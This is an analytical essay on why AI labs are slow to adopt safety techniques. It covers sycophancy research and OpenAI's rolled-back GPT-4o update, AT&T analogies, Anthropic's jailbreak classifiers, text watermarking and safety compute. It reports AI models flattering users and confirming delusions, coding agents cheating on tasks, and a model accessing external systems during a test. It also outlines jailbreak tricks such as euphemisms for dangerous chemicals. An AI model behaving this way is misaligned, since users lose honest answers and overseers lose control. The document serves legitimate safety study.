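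- They had the user tentatively suggest a wrong answer. This reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected and GPT-4 the most resistant.
- They asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, although they could identify the real poet when asked.

Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in the data that labs use for RLHF. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6%. People also favoured truthful answers.

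Sharma and colleagues next used 266 common misconceptions to test the preference model that scored Claude 2's answers during RLHF. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

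The evidence that human feedback makes sycophancy worse was mixed. Training Claude 2 harder against its preference model increased some kinds of sycophancy, while picking the highest-scoring of many answers reduced others. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began. Still, the results gave any lab a specific reason to be careful about rewarding a model for pleasing its users. Sharma and colleagues also found a simple partial remedy, which was to insert a user's request for truthful answers into the conversation. The same preference model then selected less sycophantic answers. They released their code and test questions publicly.

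### How OpenAI launched a sycophantic model anyway

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for things such as an answer's correctness, its safety and whether users like it. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

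OpenAI had already had warnings from users. In March 2025, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a flood of puzzling emails, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The senders said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them.

The same investigation, which Khaleej Times reprinted, describes HH, a candidate version of the April update. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried it and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and too lavish in its praise. OpenAI still launched the update on 24 April because of its good results with users, then withdrew it within days.

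By then, several parts of the company had each taken up some piece of the research:

| Part of OpenAI | What it had before the launch | Why that did not stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave | A written rule against sycophancy | No launch test checked whether the model followed the rule |
| Researchers | Work on mirroring and on users' emotional reliance on the chatbot | This work had not become part of the deployment process |
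| Post-training staff | A main reward signal that limited sycophancy | The new changes weakened it |
| Expert testers | A feeling that the model was slightly off | They had no measurement to support it |
| Managers who approved the launch | Good offline evaluations and A/B tests | They gave these more weight than the testers' unease |

The accounts disagree about how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. More research would not have helped in either case. If the employees are right, the managers heard a specific warning or easily could have, and the failure was mainly in the decision. If OpenAI is right, the failure came earlier,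 because the testers saw the symptoms without connecting them to a problem researchers had already named and measured.

A formal test might have changed the decision, since managers could have compared its result with the A/B figures. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points out that two public sets of sycophancy tests already existed, including the one that Sharma and colleagues released. Running them would have cost OpenAI very little, but they might not have caught this fault. The feedback test comes close, because it measures whether a model praises work just because the user wrote it. But the update also encouraged people's delusions, which none of the four tests covered. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety testing at OpenAI, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company should have had tests for sycophancy but asks what they would have shown.

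Researchers still disagree about what to measure. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature and no research on whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. A team that wanted to adopt a sycophancy test would first have had to choose among the five.

### How long the finding went unused

When OpenAI launched the update, the 2022 paper was 28 months old and the 2023 paper was 18 months old. On 2 May 2025, 29 months after the first paper and 19 months after the second, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. The lags would be slightly longer if measured to the first launch that used the new tests.

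Both papers came mostly from researchers at Anthropic, so these lags include the time the finding took to get from one lab to another. That probably wasn't the main delay, because the papers and test questions were public, two of the five assistants in the 2023 study were OpenAI's own, and OpenAI says its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the launch. OpenAI also had its own related research. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a voice feature introduced in May 2024 inspired the company's first study of the chatbot's effects on its users. Counting from that month, OpenAI had gone at most 11 months without using this line of research in its launch process.

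Anthropic, which employed the researchers, had tests for sycophancy by early summer 2025, when it and OpenAI ran their in-house evaluations on each other's models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) list sycophancy among the behaviours they chose to examine in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Techzine (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude models were also regularly sycophantic in the exercise and sometimes confirmed delusions. About 20 months after its 2023 paper, Anthropic could measure sycophancy but could not reliably prevent it.

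A lab can break even a rule that its researchers support. Redwood Research describes training runs in which one frontier lab did so by mistake.

### Testing for sycophancy since the rollback

Besides adding the evaluations, OpenAI promised to give its testers' impressions more weight in launch decisions and to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. In its first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. It also said it would refine its training and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy.

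Outsiders could not check most of this. Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The rollback was only a partial remedy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the restored March version also had sycophancy problems, and in October 2025 OpenAI brought back a warmer tone and customisable personalities.

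By 2026, academic researchers were testing more precisely where sycophancy comes from. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families, from the base model through each available stage of post-training. They measured how firmly a model held an answer separately from how far a user's claim moved it. They also varied who made the claim, how reliable that person was said to be and how strongly they stated it. Base models rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every post-trained model sometimes did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up answers they held firmly as often as ones they held loosely.

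This makes post-training the obvious place to look for a fix for that behaviour. But all the models were open, so the result doesn't show how often the leading closed models give way.

It also matters which version of a product researchers test. Most researchers use the API because they can automate it. Most of the public use a website or an app, where the lab may add its own instructions and other features. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested both. They held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 to see whether the models encouraged or resisted disordered and conspiratorial thinking. They note that researchers almost never test the chat interface. If a lab's own evaluations also leave it out, the lab could adopt a sycophancy test and still not apply it to the product most people use.

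### AT&T and the automatic telephone exchange

AT&T, the company that ran most of the American telephone network for a century, shows how slow a single firm can be even when its managers want a new technology. In early telephone systems, a caller spoke to an operator, who connected the call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented a machine to do this in 1889. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, traced what happened next:

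| Date | Event | Years since the invention |
|---|---|---|
| March 1889 | Strowger invents mechanical switching | 0 |
| Early 1900s | AT&T's first trials fail to save money or improve service | more than 10 |
| 1917 | AT&T advises its regional companies to adopt the machines in large cities | 28 |
| November 1919 | AT&T installs its first dial telephones, in Norfolk, Virginia | 31 |
| 1930 | Dial service reaches 32% of AT&T's network | 41 |
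| 1940 | Dial service reaches 60% | 51 |
| June 1978 | AT&T converts its last exchange, on an island off California | 89 |

If growth was steady in the 1930s, dial service reached half the network in about 1936. That was 47 years after the invention and 19 years after head office recommended it. Balas and Boren put the time from textbook to 50% use in medicine at 9.3 years, about half of those 19 years, although thousands of separate hospitals and doctors had to act. Telephone exchanges were harder to change than most medical habits, so the comparison is weak evidence about which kind of organisation is generally quicker. The telephone case does show that the last stage, from recommendation to wide use, can be very long even under common ownership.

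AT&T's regional companies decided when to convert each exchange, so AT&T was not really one adopter, and head office had to overcome regional managers' doubts about reliability and savings. But Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of the early delay to the number of other activities that depended on the operators. Operators helped callers who were lost, timed the calls and wrote the tickets for billing. Replacing them required new telephones, directories and accounting, sometimes new buildings, and lessons for the public in how to dial. Telephone numbers also had to change, because callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name and could not dial a name until AT&T printed letters beside the digits.

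Feigenbaum and Gross express this in a simple model. A firm has several activities, each of which involves its own task and a task shared by all of them, such as switching calls. Automating either task lowers the activity's unit cost by *α*/2. The firm also saves *β* when the two tasks use the same technology, because they fit together. Automating only the shared task saves *α*/2 on each activity but loses *β*, so it raises running costs if *β* is larger than *α*/2.

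In an invented example, *α* is 0.20, *β* is 0.15, and an activity costs 0.85 when people do everything. Automating only the switching raises the cost to 0.90. Automating everything lowers it to 0.65, but the firm must then pay for new equipment in every activity at once. A manager who tested the new switch alone would correctly conclude that it raised the cost.

The later delay had a more ordinary explanation, which is that machines saved far more in big cities than in small towns. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, and 45,000 subscribers can make more than a billion. By 1940, AT&T and the independent telephone companies had at least partly converted 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study, but only 7% of those outside the top 500. AT&T's monopoly probably wasn't the main cause of the delay, because conversion also took decades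 under the state-owned postal services in Britain (1912 to 1976) and Australia (1912 to 1991).

Some alignment techniques, like the automatic exchange, are interdependent with the systems around them. A method that changed how a lab pre-trains its models might force it to redo its post-training, evaluations and safety tests, and a small trial might make the method look worse than it was. OpenAI's reward signals are also interdependent, since adding one weakened the effect of another. But OpenAI could have added a sycophancy test to its existing launch checks with almost no change to anything else, so interdependence doesn't explain why it had none.

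### AT&T and magnetic recording

A second AT&T case is closer to the missing test, because the technology worked and managers chose not to use it. By early 1935, Clarence Hickman, an engineer at AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, had an answering machine in his office that recorded callers on magnetic tape. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, AT&T soon ordered Bell Labs to stop all research on magnetic tape. Few people knew of the work until the historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook in the company's archives and described the case in *Suppressing Innovation* (1993).

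Clark also found company memos that explain the decision. Managers feared that people would use the telephone much less if they knew someone could record them. Businessmen might worry that a recorded conversation could undo a written contract. AT&T also believed that perhaps two-thirds of calls were obscene or ethically dubious, and that the people making them would stop telephoning. People kept using telephones after recording became common, so the fear proved groundless.

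The first magnetic answering machines went on sale in the United States in 1953, 18 years after Hickman's, and they did not sell widely until the 1980s. AT&T's decision explains only part of that half-century delay, because other companies could have developed the machine and tape recorders reached America from Germany after the Second World War. But besides neglecting the invention, AT&T "actively discouraged its development and use by others", according to Clark, quoted in Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*.

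Managers at AT&T and OpenAI judged the risk in similar ways. AT&T rejected a working machine because it might reduce telephone use. OpenAI released a model partly because people used it more, even though its own testers distrusted it. At both companies, the researchers had no power over the decision, and the managers who made it were responsible for a product whose success depended on use. But AT&T knew what Hickman had built and deliberately stopped it, whereas OpenAI says it had not yet connected its research to its launch process.

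### Why AI labs should be faster than AT&T

AT&T had to convert the physical equipment in each of its thousands of telephone exchanges separately. A lab can change one model for all its users at once, as OpenAI did when its rollback reached about 500 million weekly users. Including a small group of users also costs a lab little extra, so no group has to wait the way small towns waited for AT&T until the 1970s. Once a lab decides to use a technique in its main model, the technique should reach users much faster than AT&T's conversion did.

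The cases also differed in secrecy. AT&T could hide Hickman's tape because the only working machine and the notes on it were inside Bell Labs. The sycophancy papers were public, and users could see the fault once OpenAI released the update. If users could not see a problem, a lab's managers would be under less pressure to fix it, and the lab might leave a useful finding unused for much longer.

Competition could make a company either faster or slower to use the research it has. AT&T had few rivals to take its customers if it was slow, while a lab that ignores a useful method may lose users to one that adopts it. But the April update was popular with the users who tried it, so competition for users favoured launching it.

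Both AT&T cases are also famous because they went badly. Bell Labs produced many inventions that AT&T, its parent company, did use, including a plastic insulation for telephone wires. Such improvements saved AT&T billions of dollars, according to Communications of the ACM.

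## What a safety technique costs the lab that adopts it

Labs readily adopt a safety technique if it improves their products or costs them very little. Otherwise they tend to wait until a model becomes dangerous enough to warrant it, something goes wrong in public, or a law forces them to act. The cost can fall quickly: Anthropic, for example, cut the cost of running one safeguard by more than 95% in a year. A drop that large may let a lab use a technique on all its models when it could previously justify using it on only one.

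### The alignment tax and the adoption rule

The *alignment tax*, or whatever a lab gives up to use an alignment technique, can include computing power, lost capability, harmless requests that the model now refuses, engineers' time and a later release. A lab that acts in its own interest will adopt the technique when

commercial gain + legal gain + safety gain > compute + lost capability + refusals + engineering + delay

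Each term is the lab's estimate of an expected value. The commercial gain comes from customers who prefer the changed model, and the legal gain comes from avoiding fines and lawsuits. A lab may count only part of the safety gain. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, almost all the victims would have no connection to the lab. A lab would therefore adopt too few safety techniques if it considered only its own losses, and more if its leaders also cared about the victims.

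This is a more detailed version of Redwood Research's model of pressure and inconvenience. Labs don't publish such calculations, and some of the terms are hard to express in money. But the rule helps explain why a lab might change its mind about a technique, or use it on some models and not others.

In an invented example, a lab spends $1 billion a year on running its models, and a filter against dangerous answers would add 24% to that, or $240 million. The lab values the filter at only $50 million a year, so it won't filter every model. But $40 million of that value comes from protecting its most capable model, which uses a tenth of the computing power. Filtering that model alone costs $24 million, so the lab does it. If engineers later reduce the extra cost to 1%, filtering the other models costs $9 million and is worth $10 million to the lab, so it filters them too.

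RLHF was easy for labs to adopt because it made their products better. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, points out in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025) that no law requires RLHF, but a developer without it would be at a disadvantage. The method had costs, such as the pay of human raters, but OpenAI's raters preferred a small model trained with it to a far larger one trained without it. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so the alignment tax was arguably negative.

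### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* are separate models that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a list of rules for what is allowed, and a language model uses them to generate training examples for the classifiers. The rules might permit help with college chemistry homework but not with making a chemical weapon. The classifiers are meant to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. A *universal jailbreak* works on most dangerous questions in a subject, so an attacker could use it to get help with a whole project.

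The first version of Anthropic's classifiers, from January 2025, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it used 23.7% more computing power and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. That rise amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that these costs made the system less practical to deploy. Anthropic deployed classifiers anyway with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, eight months before it published a much cheaper version, probably because the safety gain had grown. Gleave reports that the Claude 4 models gave non-experts modest help with laboratory work relevant to bioweapons, whereas the help from the earlier Sonnet 3.7 was not statistically significant.

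The cost for Opus 4 may also have been lower than 23.7%, because a classifier of a given size adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a bigger model. Anthropic also limited refusals by screening for only a few subjects. This left most other subjects unprotected, and Gleave says jailbreaking models on those subjects was still trivial in late 2025. Even on the protected subjects, his team found universal jailbreaks for both Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 within a week or two of starting to test them.

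Anthropic's researchers then looked for ways to avoid running a second model on every conversation. A language model already computes many internal numbers, called activations, as it reads and writes. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how dangerous the conversation seems. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a probe detected dangerous prompts about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation. Retraining only the last layer of the main model did slightly better than a separate classifier that needed about 25% as much computation as the main model. The researchers did not attack these detectors directly, so the detectors might be easier to fool than the tests suggested.

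The original system was also weak because it examined prompts and answers separately. Attackers could scatter pieces of a question through a long computer program, or have the model refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings". Anthropic therefore built an *exchange classifier*, which reads each answer together with its prompt. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more than the first version.

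The January 2026 system uses both ideas. A probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to an exchange classifier, and the system then combines the scores from both. Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs in the 2026 paper. The second column below shows each design's relative compute multiplied by the 23.7% from 2025.

| Design | Implied extra compute | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts |
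|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 23.7% | 0.073% | 19 |
| Exchange classifier on everything | 35.6% | 0.038% | 9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 6.6% | 0.036% | 9 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.8% | 0.050% | 5 |

The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold reduction in computing power, compares the last design with the exchange classifier. Compared with the first generation, which Anthropic published originally, the reduction is about 29-fold. The last design therefore uses 3.5% of the computing power the first generation used, or about 0.8% of the computing power needed to run the model. The 0.8% is approximate because the researchers measured the first generation's 23.7% overhead with different models. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

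Simple arithmetic explains most of the last step's saving. Suppose running the larger classifier on every exchange takes 1 unit of compute. In the third design, a classifier that needs a third as much compute reads everything and passes on about 10%, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. In the fourth, the probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055, an eighth as much. The earlier 5.4-fold saving came partly from having two stages and partly from ordinary engineering. Moving to a newer, more efficient classifier cut the compute for that part of the system to a third, so the alignment tax fell partly because of progress that had little to do with safety.

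The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 2025 figure of 0.38%. In the paper's own comparison, the first generation refused 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop about a third, and two other designs refused even less. The 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a *shadow deployment*, in which developers run a new system alongside the existing one to see what the new one would have done.

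It is also unclear how much safer the new system is. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first generation. Because they found only one, the 95% confidence interval for the new rate is wide, from about 0.1 to 28 per million, and includes the old rate of 19. Still, the researchers had strong evidence that they had cut the cost and no sign that they had weakened the protection. Testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours.

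The work also had an engineering cost that the table leaves out. The paper lists 29 authors, all at Anthropic, and they needed access to the activations of the models they were protecting. A lab that starts from the published design can skip some of the experiments, but it still has to train probes for its own models. To monitor AI agents, a lab also has to pay for both the computing power to check what the agents do and the staff to follow up on warnings.

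### The watermark that OpenAI held back

*Watermarking* hides a pattern in a model's text that a detector can later recognise. It is a safety technique rather than, strictly, an alignment technique, because it doesn't change how a model behaves towards its users. It is a useful example here because almost all of its cost is commercial. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) reports that OpenAI's benchmarks showed little or no difference in the model's performance with the watermark on.

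A language model writes by repeatedly choosing among likely next words. After "today the weather is", the likely words might include "warm" and "cool". A watermark uses a secret key to generate numbers that influence these choices, and a detector with the same key can look for the resulting pattern. The method works poorly where the model has little choice, as in mathematics. It also works poorly on short passages, which contain too few choices to reveal a pattern.

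OpenAI had a watermarking tool ready long before it used it. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the tool had been ready for about a year and that staff had argued about it for roughly two years, according to the passage quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. A person familiar with the project said that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

OpenAI said in an update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that it had waited because it put tools for audio and images first. BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool* quotes two further reasons: people could easily defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it, and the method might stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid.

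OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to release its text detector. An internal survey found that nearly a third of ChatGPT users would be put off by one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024). People often don't do what they tell surveys they will, but losing even a much smaller share of users would have been expensive. A global survey that OpenAI commissioned found four-to-one support for a detection tool, but most of the public would not have paid anything for the watermark, and some paying users would have left because of it.

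OpenAI's technical objections were reasonable, but they don't fully explain the delay. Many people who pass off AI text as their own would not bother to translate it twice, so an imperfect watermark could still catch them. Google DeepMind faced the same technical limits but deployed its own watermark, SynthID, for text as well as images and audio. Google may have had less to lose, since it earned most of its money from other products, but that is a guess.

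By the autumn of 2026 all three labs had either introduced a text watermark or begun to do so:

| Lab | Text watermark | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID | Already in use for AI-generated text by August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Based on SynthID | Worldwide, for Claude models launched since 2 August 2026; the company is working on older models |
| OpenAI | textGrain | On by default for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; optional elsewhere for API users of some models |

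*Anthropic's New AI Watermark Arrives as EU Fines for Non-Compliance Reach €15M* (International Business Times UK, 2026) covers Anthropic, and *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (Slashdot, 2026) reports the link to SynthID. Anthropic and OpenAI acted because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026 and requires developers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can recognise it. Systems already on the market have until 2 December to comply. OpenAI announced its rollout on 5 October, two months after the law took effect and about three years after the earlier tool was reportedly ready.

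The law made it riskier for a lab to refuse to watermark, because it allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Suppose EU users bring in a fifth of a lab's revenue, and a watermark would drive away 5% of their spending. The lab would lose 1% of its turnover by complying and risk losing 3% by refusing. The law also binds the lab's competitors, so users who dislike watermarks have fewer places to go. In August 2026, OpenAI was still citing competitive risk, along with false alarms, as a reason to hold off.

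OpenAI left the watermark off by default outside the EU, which suggests that it still expected to lose users over it. But Anthropic, which was under the same law, applied its watermark everywhere, despite complaints from writers who feared that light editing by Claude would mark their own work as AI-generated. The law therefore explains the timing of both companies' watermarks better than it explains how widely they applied them.

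Legal pressure can also make a lab adopt a technique before it works well. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked passages, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words) on psychology. In a separate test on passages of the same length, replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms reduced detection from about 92% to 17%.

If a university checks 1,000 such essays, 100 of them watermarked, and nobody edits the text, the detector correctly flags 95 essays and wrongly flags nine. If the 100 students with watermarked essays replace a quarter of the words, it correctly flags 17 and still wrongly flags nine, so about a third of the accusations are false. OpenAI initially gave only approved researchers and expert organisations access to the detector, which prevents such accusations but makes the watermark much less useful to the public. Desmarais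 notes in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* that the law sets no clear standard for how well a watermark has to work, so it isn't certain that textGrain complies.

### Computing power for safety research

A lab also pays for the research that makes safeguards cheap enough to use, and this research takes chips that the lab could use for other work. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to *superalignment*, the problem of aligning AI systems much smarter than people.

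Less than a year later, in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised share of computing power and had repeatedly turned down its requests.

Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, the pledge would have mattered less each year, because it covered only 20% of the computing power the company had secured by 2023. If OpenAI's total computing power doubled annually, that amount would be 5% of the total after two years and little more than 1% after four.

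*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes figures disclosed by Anthropic. In one week of 2026, safety took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for research. At most 27–38% of its spending on computing power went to serving paying customers. If all the rest counted as research, safety would get roughly 4% of the total. That week may not be typical, and safety research is hard to separate from other research because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

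Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks who should give up computing power if a lab is to do more safety research. In his model, a lab starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Over 18 months it goes from an AI system that can automate coding to one that outperforms the best human experts. Safety research reduces the risk of losing control of AI along the way, but with diminishing returns. If *s* is safety's share, the speed of learning relative to the starting point is

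½ + ½√(*s*/5%)

The first half represents what the lab learns without dedicated computing power, for example by studying models that people already use. Doubling safety's share of computing power to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and raising it to 20%, the share OpenAI pledged, speeds it up by half.

Taking the extra computing power from customers gives them a worse service but doesn't slow the lab's progress, whereas taking it from capability research delays better models. Once safety has about 15% of the total, moving one more percentage point from capability research postpones the end of the 18 months by only about three days. Which option is better for customers depends on how much computing power they could use afterwards, when the lab no longer needs chips for capability research. If they could use more than about 63.5% of the total, they would lose a lot from a delay, and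 Gan finds that the extra computing power for safety should come from their share. If they could use less than that, some of it should come from capability research.

In the main scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the value of their service over the 18 months, and the lab uses more of the extra computing power early on. This reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the probability starts at 25% instead, it falls to 14%. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the model's safety productivity is also based on that group's judgments. The results therefore depend on those judgments and are not independent evidence about the size of the risk.

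They also don't predict what a lab would choose. In Gan's model, a regulator divides the computing power, and the lab has no aims of its own. A real lab would lose revenue if it took computing power from customers, and might fall behind its rivals if it took it from capability research. It would bear these losses alone, while a lower risk of catastrophe would benefit everyone, including its rivals. If Fortune's report is right, the superalignment team may have lost its computing power to projects with a more immediate return.

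### Do incidents change the calculation?

After a public failure, a lab may find that a technique it had ignored is worth using, even though the technique hasn't changed. OpenAI promised to add a sycophancy test to its launch checks only after it had to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT too flattering. The test cost so little that even a modest increase in pressure could justify it.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after one of its models accessed external systems during a test. For a company competing closely with others, delaying a run of that size could cost more than many safeguards.

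This is good evidence that an incident can make a lab give up time. It is weaker evidence that the lab will adopt more alignment techniques, because a lab can fix the fault that caused the incident and then carry on as before. The US government was also delaying some models that summer, so OpenAI may have acted partly to avoid stricter rules.

Anthropic released its watermark in the same month as OpenAI's pause, but it did so to meet a legal deadline that companies had long known about. A law can thus lead labs to adopt a technique without an incident, and it can apply to labs that have never had one.

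Incidents may have a longer-lasting effect if they change how labs divide their resources. Gan cites a 2026 proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow AI development and spend the extra time on safety research. A lab that did this would knowingly accept the disadvantages of delay. If Anthropic means to do so, its share of research computing power for safety should rise well above 6%, and the company could publish that number regularly.

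### Safety as a selling point

Some people expect the alignment tax to matter less over time, because customers will want safe models. Gleave argues that researchers should aim for techniques so good that every developer would want them, as happened with RLHF. He thinks this is especially important because several countries now have developers near the frontier, and there is little international regulation to make them all act safely.

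Coding agents are the best evidence for this view. Gleave says AI companies have worked hard to stop these agents from cheating on programming tasks because cheating makes them less useful. A business that lets an agent edit its software loses money when the agent cheats, so it has a reason to switch to one that cheats less. Competition should then shorten the lag, since the first lab to fix the problem gains customers.

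A more honest model can attract customers only if they know it is more honest. Gleave thinks many people would accept a slightly less capable model if it didn't lie about whether it had finished a task, but they currently have no easy way to compare models on this. A lab that spent heavily on honesty might then gain few customers, because its competitors could claim to be just as honest. Independent, public comparisons could fix this and would cost far less than most alignment research.

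Comparisons won't help if users like the fault. The people who tried OpenAI's flattering update preferred it, and a published sycophancy score might not have changed their minds. Comparisons also won't help much if a safety technique benefits people other than the user. A student with a harmless chemistry question gains nothing directly from a filter against chemical weapons, and may be among the few users it wrongly refuses. Most customers are unlikely to choose a model for such a filter, but they are also unlikely to leave because of it, since it uses only about 1% of the computing power.

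## How secrecy slows the spread between labs and from outside researchers

Two safety methods with well-dated histories took 19 and 22 months to spread from one frontier lab to another, whereas since late 2022 labs have put several of their own techniques to use within about four months. Both methods were public, so secrecy doesn't explain those delays. Secrecy does add to the lag when a lab publishes late or leaves out details that a rival would need, and it may keep other methods from spreading at all. Researchers outside the labs also rarely get to test an idea on the models and data it is meant for.

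### What labs have stopped publishing

In about 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish as they turned their research into products, according to Transformer. A former OpenAI employee described a huge review process in which policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. The review process also affected which projects people started, since few researchers want to spend months on a paper the company may not clear.

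Google went further in 2023. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* cites a Washington Post report that Google's researchers could publish AI papers only after the company had a chance to use the findings in its products. Such a rule can double the time before a rival can use a finding. If Google needs nine months to build a finding into a product, and a rival needs nine months after reading the paper, the rival finishes 18 months after the discovery instead of nine.

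In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI to stop competitors from benefiting from its research (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The newspaper's report, excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), also said that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher doubted that the company would release its influential papers on transformers today.

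DeepMind also held back at least two papers relevant to safety, according to El Balad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*, an Arabic account of the same events. One suggested that Google's Gemini was less capable and less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4. The other described security flaws in ChatGPT, and DeepMind feared that publishing it would look like an attack on OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind replied that it does not block security research, but gives affected companies time to fix flaws before announcing them. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

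A six-month embargo is short compared with the 19 and 22 months that public methods took. Papers that never appear are a greater loss, and outsiders can't count them. Still, labs publish a fair amount of safety work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that safety and reliability made up about 18% of generative AI papers from five large AI companies and 13% of those from six universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Labs may be more willing to publish alignment research than other work because it reassures customers and reveals less to competitors.

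### What a paper leaves out

Even if a lab publishes a method promptly, a rival may be unable to use it. Suppose a paper shows that training on a certain kind of conversation makes a model more honest. A rival can write similar conversations from the description, but it may not learn how many to use, when to add them during post-training, how to balance them against other rewards, or which versions failed. Five such choices with three reasonable settings each give 243 combinations, and only the lab that published the method knows which ones it tried. The rival must also check that the method works on its own model, which was trained on different data.

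Strauss and colleagues list four kinds of information that AI companies keep to themselves. Each would help someone else use or check a technique:

| What the developer has | What others can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Logs of users' conversations | Find out how often a fault occurs in ordinary use |
| Reports of safety incidents | Learn which faults the safeguards missed |
| Fine-tuning data and algorithms | Repeat the training |
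| Results of internal evaluations | See what else the technique changed |

A rival lab has its own users and incidents, so it mainly lacks the other lab's training details and internal results. An independent researcher usually lacks all four.

The missing details matter less for some methods than for others. Inoculation prompting takes only a sentence to explain, and another lab could try it within days of reading the paper. A classifier that reads a model's internal activations needs far more work, because each lab has to train one for its own models.

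### How methods still pass between labs

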